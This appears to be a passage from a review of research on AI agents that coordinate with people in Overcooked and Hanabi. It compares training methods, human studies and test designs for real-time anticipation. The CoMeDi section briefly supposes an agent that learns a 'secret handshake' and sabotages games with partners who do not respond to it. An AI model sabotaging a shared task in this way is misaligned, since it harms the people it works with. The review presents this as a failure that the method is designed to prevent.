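Differences in how the agents used the pots may help explain the results. On layouts with two pots, people and the fictitious co-play agent used both about equally, while the other agents used one much more than the other. Carroll and colleagues had noticed the same pattern in a self-play agent, which would wait at its usual pot while the person filled the other one.

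These results support the explanation, which Carroll and colleagues thought unlikely, that practice in a wide range of situations can matter more than a realistic model of people. The human model was at a disadvantage in this comparison, though, because Strouse and colleagues had only five human games per layout and reserved half of them for the test clone, while Carroll and colleagues had 12 to 17. In two-player Hanabi, by contrast, the best response to a clone scored higher than fictitious co-play.

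Fictitious co-play also does not explicitly predict what a person will do. Any anticipation is implicit in its choice of actions, and Strouse and colleagues did not test it separately. Participants' comments suggest that they did some of the adapting themselves. One wrote that a partner would sometimes pick a role and keep to it, "allowing me to take the other role", and found this the most efficient way to work.

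Partners that train separately may still end up with similar conventions. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) therefore rewards each new partner for playing well with itself and badly with the earlier ones. This can go wrong if an agent learns a secret handshake, such as putting a plate in an odd place and then sabotaging the game if its partner doesn't pick the plate up. The agent would score badly with all partners that don't know the handshake, even those that cook in the same way.

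To prevent this, the researchers start some practice games with a mixture of moves from familiar and unfamiliar partnerships, then switch to self-play without warning. An agent that sabotages a game after a failed handshake now risks lowering its own score.

In a test with 25 people in Coordination Ring, the CoMeDi method averaged 3.68 points, compared with 2.08 for self-play and 2.48 for a version without protection against handshakes. People scored 3.25 with an expert human partner.

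Sarkar and colleagues also checked which of the eight conventions in CoMeDi's training people seemed to follow. Twenty people most often followed the first convention, three the eighth and two the third. Nobody kept to one convention throughout. The cook who changes direction in the ring-shaped kitchen may therefore be typical, and an agent that quickly decides what type of partner it has may often be wrong. The data came from games with CoMeDi, so the agent may have influenced which conventions people followed.

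### Partners with hidden preferences

Even a varied set of partners can leave out something people commonly do. In most of these methods, every partner tries to earn the game's reward, but people may have other goals. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2023) uses a layout called Distant Tomato to show this. Teams can make soup from three onions or three tomatoes, but the tomatoes are further away, so onion soup is more efficient.

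All the partners in fictitious co-play learned to make only onion soup. The agent that trained with them also made only onion soup, even when its partner was clearly collecting tomatoes. It would add an onion to a pot of tomatoes, which made the soup worthless. More partners of the same kind wouldn't have helped, since none had any reason to make tomato soup.

The solution proposed by Yu and colleagues is to give practice partners their own hidden rewards:

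$$R_w(s,a_1,a_2)=\phi(s,a_1,a_2)^{\top}w$$

The vector $\phi$ records events such as picking up a tomato or delivering a soup, and the weights $w$ set how much the partner likes or dislikes each one. The researchers choose the weights at random, train a partner for each set and remove partners that behave too similarly. The final agent then trains with a mixture of these partners and ordinary ones that pursue the game's reward.

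With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in the pot, teams with the new agent averaged 278 points, compared with 16 for fictitious co-play and no more than 23 for two related methods.

Yu and colleagues also recruited 60 volunteers and split them into five groups, each playing one layout. In Distant Tomato, the new agent made an average of 0.21 wrong additions to a pot that already contained tomatoes, while the others made 0.37 to 0.41. It was also the only agent that added tomatoes to such a pot, which it did 1.41 times on average. When people preferred onions, their teams scored almost as well with this more flexible agent as with fictitious co-play, averaging 340 and 344 points respectively.

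Scores improved most in layouts that allowed several strategies. In Many Orders, which has three pots, teams averaged 383 points with the new agent and no more than 324 with the other agents, which mostly neglected the middle pot. In two of the simpler layouts, scores were about the same.

The study also had participants play freely and rank the agents by helpfulness before they tried to score as high as possible. Yu and colleagues did this because people who want a high score may adapt to the agent. If someone who likes tomatoes gives up and makes onion soup, the team does well, but the score doesn't show that the agent ignored what the person wanted.

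The paper proves that some hidden reward can account for any fixed human policy. This guarantee is weaker than it may seem, because a reward that is the same whatever happens makes every policy equally good and so accounts for all of them. The proof doesn't show that a random search will find the preferences real people have, and it doesn't cover people who change their policy as they learn about the agent.

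### Searching for difficult partners

Random sampling may give the agent a lot of practice with partners it can already handle. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues, 2025) presents GOAT, a method that instead trains a second program, the adversary, to look for partners with whom the agent does badly.

An adversary that could create any partner would create one that ruined the game, so GOAT limits it to partners from a generative model trained on 100,000 simulated cooperative games. The model turns a list of 16 numbers into a partner, and the adversary can change only those numbers. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) introduced this kind of partner model, which can also learn from small amounts of human data.

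Even these partners include some who are no use to anyone. An adversary that only tried to lower the team's score kept choosing such partners, including one that stood still in a corner. GOAT's adversary instead looks for the largest value of

$$\text{regret}=J(\pi_P,\pi_P)-J(\pi_A,\pi_P)$$

where $\pi_P$ is the partner and $\pi_A$ the agent. A partner that stands still earns nothing even with a copy of itself, so choosing it gains the adversary nothing. Regret is high only if the partner can cooperate well but the agent hasn't learned how. As the agent improves with one kind of partner, the adversary moves on to another.

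Forty people each played six rounds, with a different agent in every round. The study used two layouts, Counter Circuit and the more complex Multi-Strategy Counter, where teams can cook with onions or tomatoes. On the complex layout, teams with GOAT scored 38% higher than teams with the previous best method, which chose partners at random from the same kind of generative model. On Counter Circuit, the two methods' scores did not differ significantly. Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that both were close to the highest possible score.

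Some of the reported p-values are as small as $10^{-180}$, which isn't plausible with 40 people and one score per round. The tests probably treated many related measurements as independent, so the evidence is weaker than it appears. A 38% difference is still large, but the experiment needs repeating with more people and layouts.

During training, GOAT's adversary keeps replacing the agent's partners with harder ones, whereas a person usually becomes easier to work with as they learn the agent's habits.

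### Varying partners and kitchens together

The agents described so far trained separately for each layout, so they may have learned the layout as much as how to cooperate. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) varied both partners and kitchens in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*. They trained six partners by self-play in thousands of randomly generated kitchens and saved a copy of each at an early, a middle and a late stage. Their agent, CECP, then trained with all of these partners in random kitchens that did not include the five standard layouts.

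CECP also has to predict the next state of the game after each of its own actions. To get this right, it has to work out what its partner is about to do, such as putting an onion in a pot. The agent uses the same internal summary of the game so far to make this prediction and to choose its actions, but it doesn't use the prediction to choose them.

Seventy-three people each played one game with each of six agents, in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. CECP scored significantly higher on average than the other five, which included fictitious co-play, CoMeDi and an agent trained by self-play in varied kitchens. Fictitious co-play and CoMeDi had trained on the test layouts, but CECP had not. Participants also rated CECP as more adaptable and less frustrating than the other agents.

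The researchers then tested how well CECP predicted its partner's movements. They compared the partner's current position with its position in the predicted next state to see whether CECP expected it to move up, down, left or right, or stay still. CECP's predictions were well above chance for artificial partners and above chance for people. It predicted people's movements more accurately in games where the team scored more points.

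This is one of the few direct measurements of forecast accuracy and team score in the same live games, but it doesn't show that better forecasts caused better teamwork. Zhang and colleagues suggest that skilled players are easier to predict, and skilled players also score more with any partner. The correlation is across different people playing with CECP, so it doesn't show whether predicting the same people better would help them more.

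Beating chance may also be easy. If chance means one in five, a model could beat it by always predicting no movement, since Laidlaw and Dragan found that people do nothing for most of a game. A more informative test would compare CECP with that rule, or count only the steps on which the person moved.

Without the prediction task, separately trained copies of the agent cooperated clearly less well with one another. This is more direct evidence that the task matters, but Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with people.

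They also caution that they don't fully understand why the task helps. CECP's internal summary mostly captures how skilled the partner is, not what the partner intends to do next. In one Coordination Ring situation, one pot needs one more onion and a nearer pot needs two. With a well-trained artificial partner, CECP tends to use the nearer pot, apparently because the partner can be expected to bring the last onion. With a less trained partner, CECP tends to fill the other pot itself, so that at least one soup starts cooking.

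## Actions as signals: conventions in Hanabi

In Overcooked, a partner's action matters mostly for its physical effect, such as adding an onion to the pot. A Hanabi hint gives information instead of moving cards, so its value depends on what the other player does next. A player therefore chooses a hint by guessing how the partner will interpret it, and the partner interprets it by guessing why the player chose it.

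*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) uses the term *grounded* for information that the rules guarantee, for example that a hinted card is green. If both players have agreed to name a card's colour only when the card is playable, the same hint also means "play this card", but that meaning depends entirely on their agreement.

### One red hint, two readings

Suppose that Ana is playing with an agent. The stacks have reached red 2, yellow 3, green 1, blue 2 and white 1, and both players normally discard their oldest card first. Ana can see the agent's hand, but the agent can't:

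| Position | Card | Use to the team |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (newest) | Green 4 | Needed later, and another copy remains |
| 2 | Blue 1 | None, because blue 1 is already on its stack |
| 3 | White 4 | Needed later, and another copy remains |
| 4 | Yellow 2 | None, because yellow 2 is already on its stack |
| 5 (oldest) | Red 5 | Needed later, and there is no other copy |

The agent is about to discard the red 5. To prevent this, Ana gives a red hint, which points out only the fifth card.

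The agent can narrow down the card by counting. Two red 1s, a red 2 and a red 4 are in the discard pile, and Ana holds no red cards. That leaves four red cards the agent can't see, which are two 3s, one 4 and the 5. To go further, it needs a view of why Ana gave the hint:

$$P(\text{card}\mid\text{hint})\propto P(\text{card})\,P(\text{hint}\mid\text{card})$$

The last factor is the convention. Under a "play" rule, Ana gives a colour hint only for a card that is playable now. Under a "keep" rule, she gives one only for a card that the team needs and can't replace. Both rules cover only hints that apply to a single card, which keeps the sums simple.

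| Possible card | Literal content only | "Play" rule | "Keep" rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red 3 (playable) | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| Red 4 (last copy) | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| Red 5 (only copy) | 25% | 0% | 50% |

Ana is using the "keep" rule. An agent that assumes the "play" rule will play the red 5, which loses the team a life and limits its score to 24. An agent that assumes the "keep" rule will discard the useless yellow 2.

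The two agents could still have predicted Ana's hint equally well. Each rule calls for a red hint with two of the four hidden red cards, so two models that differ only in this rule give the hint the same probability before she gives it. If the hint was the most likely move, both models predicted it correctly and with the same cross-entropy, but only one of them leads to the right reply.

Recordings could expose the mistake later, because they would show players keeping their cards after such hints. But if the situation is rare, the error hardly affects the average loss, as with the rare plays that Fukushima and Puphal's clone got wrong.

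### Private codes from self-play

Agents that train together can give hints almost any meaning. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) presents an agent that averaged 24.17 points when playing with itself, under scoring that keeps points after a third mistake. After a red or yellow hint, its partner played its newest card on the next move more than 80% of the time. This is efficient because players usually know least about their newest card, and a single hint gets it played. After a white or blue hint, the partner discarded its newest card over 25% of the time. The agents got about 40% of their information about their hands from conventions.

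All the best agents in that study used two colours to mark the newest card as playable, but nothing in the game makes red and yellow a better choice than any other pair. Five colours make ten possible pairs, so two agents that chose at random would pick the same pair one time in ten. Bard and colleagues found that learning agents trained separately scored barely above zero when they played together.

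*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) compared 12 self-play agents, which averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 with one another. In one pairing, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner read the hint as "play your second card". A person playing with such an agent can misread its hints in the same way.

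### Other-play: removing arbitrary choices

Hu and colleagues explain their solution with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers without communicating. If they choose the same lever, they earn 0.9 points for the tenth lever and 1 point for any other. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine 1-point levers and earn 1 point with their own partner. But strangers who choose among the nine at random match only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11 points. The tenth lever is the only one they can both single out, so they earn 0.9 points if they both choose it.

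Other-play trains an agent to make this kind of choice:

$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{\phi\sim\Phi}\left[J(\pi^1,\phi(\pi^2))\right]$$

Here $\pi^1$ and $\pi^2$ are the two players' parts of the policy, and $\Phi$ is the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged. In Hanabi, these are the 120 ways of rearranging the five colours. Training works as follows:

1. Before each game, the program draws a random relabelling of the colours for each player, so one player's red may be the other's blue.
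2. The agents play the game, each seeing all cards and hints in its own colours.
3. The program updates the policy according to the score. A rule such as "red means play your newest card" now earns little, because the partner usually sees the hint as another colour. Rules based on rank still work.

This raised the average score between separately trained agents from 2.52 to 15.32. Agents also trained to predict which of their cards were playable improved from 17.65 to 22.07. Scores with their own training partners stayed at about 24.

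Some private codes survive other-play because they treat all colours alike. For example, one other-play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Other-play also requires the designer to supply the list of relabellings.

Other-play in effect assumes that a person uses the same kind of strategy as the agent but makes the arbitrary choices at random, so it doesn't account for people's shared habits. Hu and colleagues found that their agent often used colour hints to tell its partner to save a card, a convention they describe as easy to understand but not typical of experienced players. Someone who followed the "play" rule with this agent would lose the red 5.

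In a first test with people, 20 members of a board game club played one game with the other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They knew Hanabi but were not experts, and they received no information about the agents. Two different people played each deck, one with each agent.

Teams averaged 15.75 points with other-play and 9.15 with self-play. Other-play did better on 15 of the 20 decks, tied on two and did worse on three ($p=0.004$). Teams made a third mistake in 45% of games with other-play and 85% with self-play, but kept their points. Under the published rules, those games would have scored zero, so the averages could not have exceeded 13.75 and 3.75.

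The self-play agent in this test had averaged 20.99 points with agents that differed from it only in their random starting values, but these good results didn't carry over to people.

### Off-belief learning: fixing how an agent reads the past

Off-belief learning controls what an agent may infer from its partner's actions. The method in *Off-Belief Learning* has four steps:

1. Choose a baseline policy $\pi_0$. The first baseline makes every move at random.
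2. Train a network to estimate the agent's own hand, assuming that all past moves came from $\pi_0$.
3. Draw possible hands from this estimate, and train a new policy $\pi_1$ to earn the most points if both players follow $\pi_1$ from now on.
4. Use $\pi_1$ as the baseline for the next level, and repeat.

The value that the agent maximises in the third step is

$$V^{\pi_0\rightarrow\pi_1}(\tau^i)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim B_{\pi_0}(\tau^i)}\left[V^{\pi_1}(\tau)\right]$$

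where $\tau^i$ is what player $i$ has seen, $B_{\pi_0}$ is the estimate of the full game under the baseline, and $V^{\pi_1}$ is the expected score from there on.

In the game with Ana, a level 1 agent would assume that its partner moves at random, so it couldn't infer anything about the card's rank from the choice of a red hint. It would rely on the hint's literal content, which gives a 50% chance that the card is playable. A level 2 agent can infer more from the choice because it assumes that the hint came from a level 1 player, who chooses hints to pass on useful facts.

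Hu and colleagues use a small game to illustrate why the method treats the past and the future differently. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. The team gains 10 points for a right guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch on a light, which has no agreed meaning, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet. She can also quit and take 1 point.

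Self-play agents use the light as a code for the pet. With separately trained partners, they gain 10 points about half the time and lose 10 the other half. An agent that expects Bob to guess at random has no reason to show him the pet, so it quits. An off-belief agent treats the light as uninformative but expects Bob to guess sensibly once he sees the pet, so it removes the barrier. It earns 5 points with any partner trained the same way.

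Hu and colleagues prove that a given baseline leads to exactly one policy, apart from training errors, if the setting for randomness in the agent's choices is fixed. The table shows average Hanabi scores with separately trained copies and with two unfamiliar agents, one that communicates mainly through rank hints and one mainly through colour hints.

| Agent | Separately trained copies | Rank-hinting agent | Colour-hinting agent |
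|---|---|---|---|
| Other-play | 21.77 | 22.81 | 4.05 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.21 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.24 | 15.99 | 18.74 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.68 | 15.61 | 20.68 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 21.78 |

At level 1, a team can score nearly 21 points without conventions. Later levels add conventions, which help only if the partner uses compatible ones. From level 2 to level 4, scores rose with the colour-hinting agent but fell with the rank-hinting one. Other-play's high score with the rank-hinting agent is unsurprising because that agent was also trained by other-play.

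Off-belief learning assumes that people start from literal meanings and add a few steps of reasoning. This may suit strangers who know only the rules, but it suits players with a long list of agreed conventions less well, which may be why the method did so badly with the Will-Hanabi bot. Hu and colleagues also note that people adapt to each other and can introduce conventions within a game, which their method does not reproduce. They tested it with a bot trained to imitate human play, not with people.

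### Equal scores, different opinions

A team's score may not show whether the person understood their partner. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) compared the other-play agent with SmartBot, which follows handwritten rules. Twenty-nine people played three games with each agent, without knowing which was which. The researchers varied the order and asked for ratings after every game and at the end.

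The agents' scores did not differ significantly ($p=0.709$), but in the final comparison participants significantly favoured SmartBot on all seven questions about preference, trust, understanding, reliability and skill. An eighth question, on mental workload, showed no clear difference. One participant complained about the other-play agent, "I gave him information and he just throws it away."

The 19 participants who rated themselves as experienced gave the other-play agent worse ratings than the 10 novices did, but the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. This is probably because experienced players expect hints to have familiar meanings and notice when a partner ignores them.

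Some people preferred the partner with whom they scored less. Three participants reached 24 points in a game with other-play. Their totals over three games were 57, 68 and 70 with other-play and 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot, but all three chose the strongest possible preference for SmartBot.

The study doesn't prove that the two agents were equally good partners. Scores in Hanabi vary a lot with the deck, which the researchers did not control, and 29 people may be too few to reveal a moderate difference.

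*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger Hanabi experiment with 241 people. The study first measured agents without human players, using task performance and measures from information theory and game theory, then examined how these measurements correlated with people's preferences. A measure that reliably predicted preferences would let designers screen agents before recruiting participants.

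### Agents that stay close to human play

Another way to avoid private codes is to penalise moves that people would be unlikely to make. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* describes an agent called piKL3, built from about 240,000 games on the website Board Game Arena. An ordinary best response to a clone can learn odd signals that happen to work because the clone reacts to them in some accidental way. To discourage this, piKL3 weighs expected points against human habit:

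$$P(a)\propto\pi_{\text{human}}(a)\,\exp\left[\frac{Q(a)}{\lambda}\right]$$

$Q(a)$ is the expected score after move $a$, and a larger $\lambda$ keeps the agent closer to human play. The researchers used this rule, with several values of $\lambda$, to create model players of different strengths. They then trained a best response to these players, with a weaker constraint to stay close to human moves. During play, the agent stays close to that best response but also looks ahead to catch serious mistakes.

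In the first experiment, each of 56 testers played with a human expert, an ordinary best response and piKL3, in random order. These are the average scores, with standard errors:

| Testers | With a human expert | With the ordinary best response | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (56) | 14.54 ± 1.47 | 16.73 ± 1.27 | 17.18 ± 1.28 |
| Newcomers (2) | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 10.00 ± 7.07 |
| Beginners (17) | 9.12 ± 2.65 | 14.82 ± 2.42 | 14.47 ± 2.63 |
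| Intermediate (23) | 14.57 ± 2.27 | 19.48 ± 1.64 | 18.52 ± 1.79 |
| Experts (14) | 23.14 ± 0.60 | 16.93 ± 2.41 | 19.29 ± 2.14 |

The evidence that the agents outperformed the human experts is weak, because piKL3's overall lead of 2.64 points is only about 1.4 times its standard error if the two averages are treated as independent. The two agents' scores also did not differ significantly from each other.

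The results by skill level are more informative, although the groups are small. Pairs of experts averaged 23.14 points, but experts paired with beginners averaged 9.12. The researchers suggest that experts do well together because their community has settled on a few well-known sets of conventions. A beginner who doesn't know these conventions may find an expert's hints as obscure as a self-play agent's. The agents learned from a site with a wider range of players and fewer experts, which may explain why they suited the less experienced testers better.

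In the second experiment, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games in total, and they knew which agent they were playing with. They averaged 22.23 points over 113 games with piKL3 and 21.21 over 111 games with the ordinary best response ($p=0.097$). They had perfect scores in 32% of games with piKL3 and 23% with the best response ($p=0.058$). Neither difference is significant at the usual 5% level. Both averages are higher than the expert testers' single-game scores, perhaps because people learned the agents' habits, as they did in the kitchen game. But the two experiments recruited their players separately, so the comparison can't establish this.

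### Adapting to a new convention

If a partner uses an unfamiliar convention, a good player should learn it within a few games. Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-shot Coordination*, measured how quickly agents do this. Their measure is *adaptation regret*, the total number of points lost while learning:

$$R_T=T\,C^*-\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}C_t\right]$$

$C_t$ is the score in game $t$, and $C^*$ is the highest possible score, set at 25. Suppose one agent scores 15 in each of 100 games, while another scores 5 in each of the first 20 and 22 in each of the rest. After 20 games, the first agent has the lower regret, 200 compared with 400. After all 100, the second has the lower regret, 640 compared with 1,000. The agents' ranking therefore depends on how long the partnership lasts.

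Nekoei and colleagues paired several kinds of trained agent with five partners whose policies stayed fixed. The agents continued their reinforcement learning as they played. They typically needed millions of games to adapt to a partner trained by another method. Even after careful tuning, none adapted well in fewer than thousands of games.

Agents that played well with unfamiliar partners did not always learn quickly. The off-belief agent eventually reached the highest scores, but agents trained by simple self-play had lower regret at first. None of the methods trained agents to adapt.

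Continued reinforcement learning discovers a convention slowly because it changes the agent's policy a little at a time. A person who plays a red 5 after Ana's colour hint and loses a life might guess at once that her colour hints mean "keep". An agent could do something similar by choosing among several known strategies according to the partner's moves. Nekoei and colleagues point out that this works well only if one of those strategies is close to the partner's.

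People may change their own conventions at the same time. In the 2021 study by Siu and colleagues, scores rose from the first set of three games to the second ($p=0.009$). Since the agent changed between sets, this rise could reflect practice with the game or its interface. The rise within each set, where people could learn one agent's habits, was not quite significant ($p=0.061$). Nekoei and colleagues left for future work the case where partners also learn.

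### Being told a convention and working it out

Language models can use a convention that someone describes to them in writing. To show that it can infer one, a model has to change its replies after seeing the moves of a partner who follows a rule the model has not been given. With Ana, the model would have to start keeping the cards she hints without being told the "keep" rule.

The language-model test by Dizdarević and colleagues measures the use of written conventions. A description of the conventions raised DeepSeek-R1's two-player score, but the model had no record of earlier games from which to learn a partner's habits.

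Ramesh and colleagues varied how much help their 17 models received. A minimal prompt gave the state of the game and what each player had learned directly from hints. A fuller prompt listed the possible identities of each card, added general strategy advice and asked the model to calculate probabilities. The fuller prompt helped nearly all the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but lowered the scores of all but one of the others. The best models, which date from 2025, averaged about 15 to 18 points.

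In a third version, each model had to track what the other players knew and carry its notes into its next turn. The best models could do this, but not reliably. This version is closer to human play, though tracking what players can deduce from hints is different from learning what a particular partner means by them.

When Ramesh and colleagues mixed different language models in a team, the team's score was between the scores the weaker and stronger models achieved with copies of themselves. Self-play agents often score very poorly in such mixed teams, so the language models seem to depend less on private codes. They may have learned to play in similar ways from public text, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

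The newer models that Chirra and colleagues tested finished their programs before play began, so they could not revise their strategy after meeting a partner. Written conventions helped Claude Fable 5.1's programs play with the Will-Hanabi bot but not with the challenge's proxies. A written convention is therefore useful only if the partner follows it, and a model has to watch the partner's play to find out.

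## Designing tests of real-time anticipation

A test of real-time anticipation has to record the agent's forecast of what its partner will do before the partner acts. A good team score doesn't prove that the agent anticipated its partner's move, because the agent may have reacted quickly or the partner may have stepped aside. The game must also keep running while the agent computes, unlike in Hanabi, where play waits while a player works out what a hint means. In a shared kitchen, an agent that works out too late where its partner is going will already be in the way. The forecast must also concern a situation that the pair produced through their own play.

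The forecast also has to come early enough to use. Suppose that the agent makes a forecast at time $t_f$, takes time $c$ to choose its action and time $m$ to carry it out, and that the partner acts at time $t_H$. The forecast can help only if

$$t_f+c+m\le t_H$$

If the agent forecasts a move 0.6 seconds ahead, chooses in 0.3 seconds and needs 0.2 seconds to step out of the aisle, it has 0.1 seconds to spare. If choosing takes 0.5 seconds instead, the agent is 0.1 seconds late.

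### Fitting the last movement and forecasting the next

A model can explain what a person has just done without being able to predict what they will do next. *Predictive-Coding-Based Autonomous Regulation of Internally Generated and Externally Coupled Processing* (Oyama, Sawada and Tani, 2026) measured both abilities while a person guided the arms of a humanoid robot. A neural network tracked four of the robot's joint angles and generated the motion the robot tried to make.

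The *fitting error* measures how closely the network reproduced the last 100 time steps after adjusting its internal state to them. The *forecast error* is the difference between the network's prediction for the next step and the actual position, which the network had not yet seen.

The robot had a strict mode, in which it kept close to movement patterns learned in training, and a loose mode, in which it followed the person more. A high fitting error made the robot likely to switch to loose mode. The table shows the average change from strict to loose. Excess torque is a signal from the robot's controller that rises when the robot and the person push against each other.

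| What the person did | Fitting error | Forecast error | Excess torque (N·m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated one learned movement | 0.0287 → 0.0094 (−67%) | 0.328 → 0.115 (−65%) | 6.86 → 3.57 (−48%) |
| Changed movement every 100 steps | 0.0251 → 0.0062 (−75%) | 0.254 → 0.119 (−53%) | 6.84 → 2.65 (−61%) |
| Moved freely | 0.0298 → 0.0117 (−61%) | 0.432 → 0.345 (−20%) | 13.14 → 10.89 (−17%) |

With free movement, the loose mode greatly improved the fit to recent motion but improved the forecast much less. The fitting error fell by 61%, but it squares each difference, so its units differ from the forecast error's and its percentage changes look larger. The square root of the fitting error fell by about 37%, which is still almost twice the fall in forecast error.

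In the other two tasks, the person used movements that the network had learned, so the network could predict what came next by recognising the current movement. This was not possible when the person moved freely. Scoring only the fit would not have revealed this difference.

The experiment was small, with one of the researchers guiding the robot and averages taken over four trained networks. The robot also switched modes according to its own errors, so the two modes cover different moments of play and the comparison between them was not randomised.

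### What each test design isolates

The most direct test is to ask for a forecast during play:

1. Before the study, the researchers choose the moments that matter, such as any time both players are heading for the aisle.
2. At each of these moments, the agent saves its probabilities for the partner's next few actions, along with the time.
3. The game continues without a pause.
4. Afterwards, the researchers compare the forecasts with what the partner did. They also score simple rules, such as "the partner will stay put" or "the partner will repeat the last action".

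This separates knowledge of the partner from skill at the game. Showing that the agent used the forecast requires a different test. People are harder to question this way, because a pause gives them time to think and a question during play takes their attention off the game.

Changing the partner's habit mid-game tests whether the agent has learned about this particular partner. A programmed partner might walk clockwise for the first half of a game and anticlockwise for the second, while a control partner never changes. The researchers count how many meetings the agent's forecasts take to recover. If the forecasts don't get worse after the change, the agent was probably relying on the current situation and not on the partner's habits. Replacing the partner without warning tests the same thing, and bringing the original partner back shows whether the agent still remembers it.

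In Oyama and colleagues' second task, the person changed movements in sequences that broke the pattern of the training data. The network's learned parameters stayed fixed, so the robot could follow the new movement but could not learn the new sequence.

To find out what forecasts are worth, researchers can supply them from outside and keep the rest of the agent the same. The agent plays with its own model's forecasts, with perfect ones, with delayed ones and with shuffled ones, which come from other moments in the game. Shuffling keeps the overall mix of predicted moves but breaks the link with what the partner is about to do. The share of the possible benefit that the model delivers is

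$$\frac{J_{\text{model}}-J_{\text{shuffled}}}{J_{\text{perfect}}-J_{\text{shuffled}}}$$

where each $J$ is the average team score under that condition. If a team earns 100 points with shuffled forecasts, 130 with the model's and 160 with perfect ones, the model delivers half of what forecasting could add for this agent. A further condition with no forecasts is useful because an agent that trusts shuffled forecasts may do worse than one that has none.

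Driving researchers have run parts of this design, using perfect forecasts taken from recordings and time limits that made slow predictors' forecasts arrive late. In a live game, a perfect forecast is possible only a short time ahead, because the partner's later moves depend on what the agent does next. A programmed partner can send the agent its next action before taking it. With a human partner, the software could send the agent each key press one step before carrying it out, although the person might notice the lag.

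The last design is to run the same game with and without a time limit. Both players move simultaneously in each version, but in one the game pauses until the agent finishes computing. The difference in score measures how much the agent's slowness lowers the score.

### Language models against the clock

Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) used this design with language models in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*. They built three games that advance at a fixed rate: crossing a busy road, steering a growing snake towards food, and a version of Overcooked. If the model hasn't chosen a move in time, the game makes a default one, which in Overcooked is to stand idle.

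The researchers measured time in tokens, the small pieces of text that a model generates. The game moved on after every 32,000, 16,000, 8,000 or 4,000 tokens. Measuring time this way makes the results independent of computer speed and easy to repeat. The best design showed the same advantage in separate real-time tests. Token counts are less suitable for comparing different families of models, because they divide text into tokens differently.

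Wen and colleagues compared three kinds of agent:

- **The planning agent** used the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and could think through several steps of the game before acting.
- **The reactive agent** used DeepSeek-V3, which answers without long reasoning, and chose a move at every step.
- **AgileThinker** ran both models in parallel. The fast model chose each move after reading the latest state of the game and whatever the slow model had written so far.

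Scores range from 0 to 1 and are averaged over the games. As the time limit tightened, the planning agent's score fell from 0.92 to 0.05, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.90 to 0.58. The reactive agent handled the time limits well, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 on harder versions of the games, while AgileThinker's fell from 0.88 to 0.50. Cutting the slow model's reasoning short didn't help, because it usually had no move ready by then.

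With unlimited time, the planning agent would have appeared to be the best agent or close to it. The scripted Overcooked partner changed its behaviour during play, but the scores combine planning, speed and knowledge of the partner. The study therefore measures how well agents act in time rather than how well they forecast the partner's behaviour.

*Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar conflict between speed and skill in a harder, real-time version of Overcooked. Language models of different sizes first played alone for 20 games each, and a simple program with fixed rules outperformed all of them. Models with fewer than 20 billion parameters answered quickly but often earned almost nothing per action. Some larger models chose useful actions but took so long that penalties for missed orders pushed their scores below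 zero.

The researchers then combined the two approaches in DPT-Agent. A rule-based program keeps the cook moving while a language model works in the background. The model records inferences about the partner's tendencies, reviews what has gone well or badly, and changes the program's rules by writing code. DPT-Agent outperformed other language-model agents with both programmed and human partners. Its forecasts can guide the choice of dish or task, but they arrive too slowly to determine who steps aside in the next half-second.

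These experiments used models from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. Faster and more capable models will move the point at which thinking takes too long, but a test that pauses the game will still be unable to measure that point.

### Measures other than the score

Two teams can earn the same score in very different ways. The person might wait for the agent all the time, or do most of the work and keep walking around it. Researchers who study *fluency*, meaning how smoothly partners' actions fit together, use several measures to tell such cases apart:

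| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Human idle time | Share of the task during which the person is waiting |
| Robot idle time | Share of the task during which the robot or agent is waiting |
| Concurrent activity | Share of the task during which both are active |
| Concurrent idleness | Share of the task during which neither is active |
| Functional delay | Time from the end of one partner's action to the start of the other's next action; negative if they overlap |
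| Resource delay | Time between a partner being ready to use something and it becoming available |
| Collisions | Number of times both try to enter the same space |
| Yielding | Share of these conflicts in which the person gives way, not the agent |

The first six measures come from research on robots, and the last two suit tasks with shared space. No single measure is enough, since a person who does everything alone has no idle time, and an agent can avoid all collisions by standing in a corner. Yielding is especially informative in Overcooked, because an agent can look considerate when the person has learned to keep out of its way. In the Coordination Ring test by Sarkar and colleagues, participants complained that the self-play agent often blocked them, a problem that a count of soups shows only indirectly.

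### Does anticipation save time or just please people?

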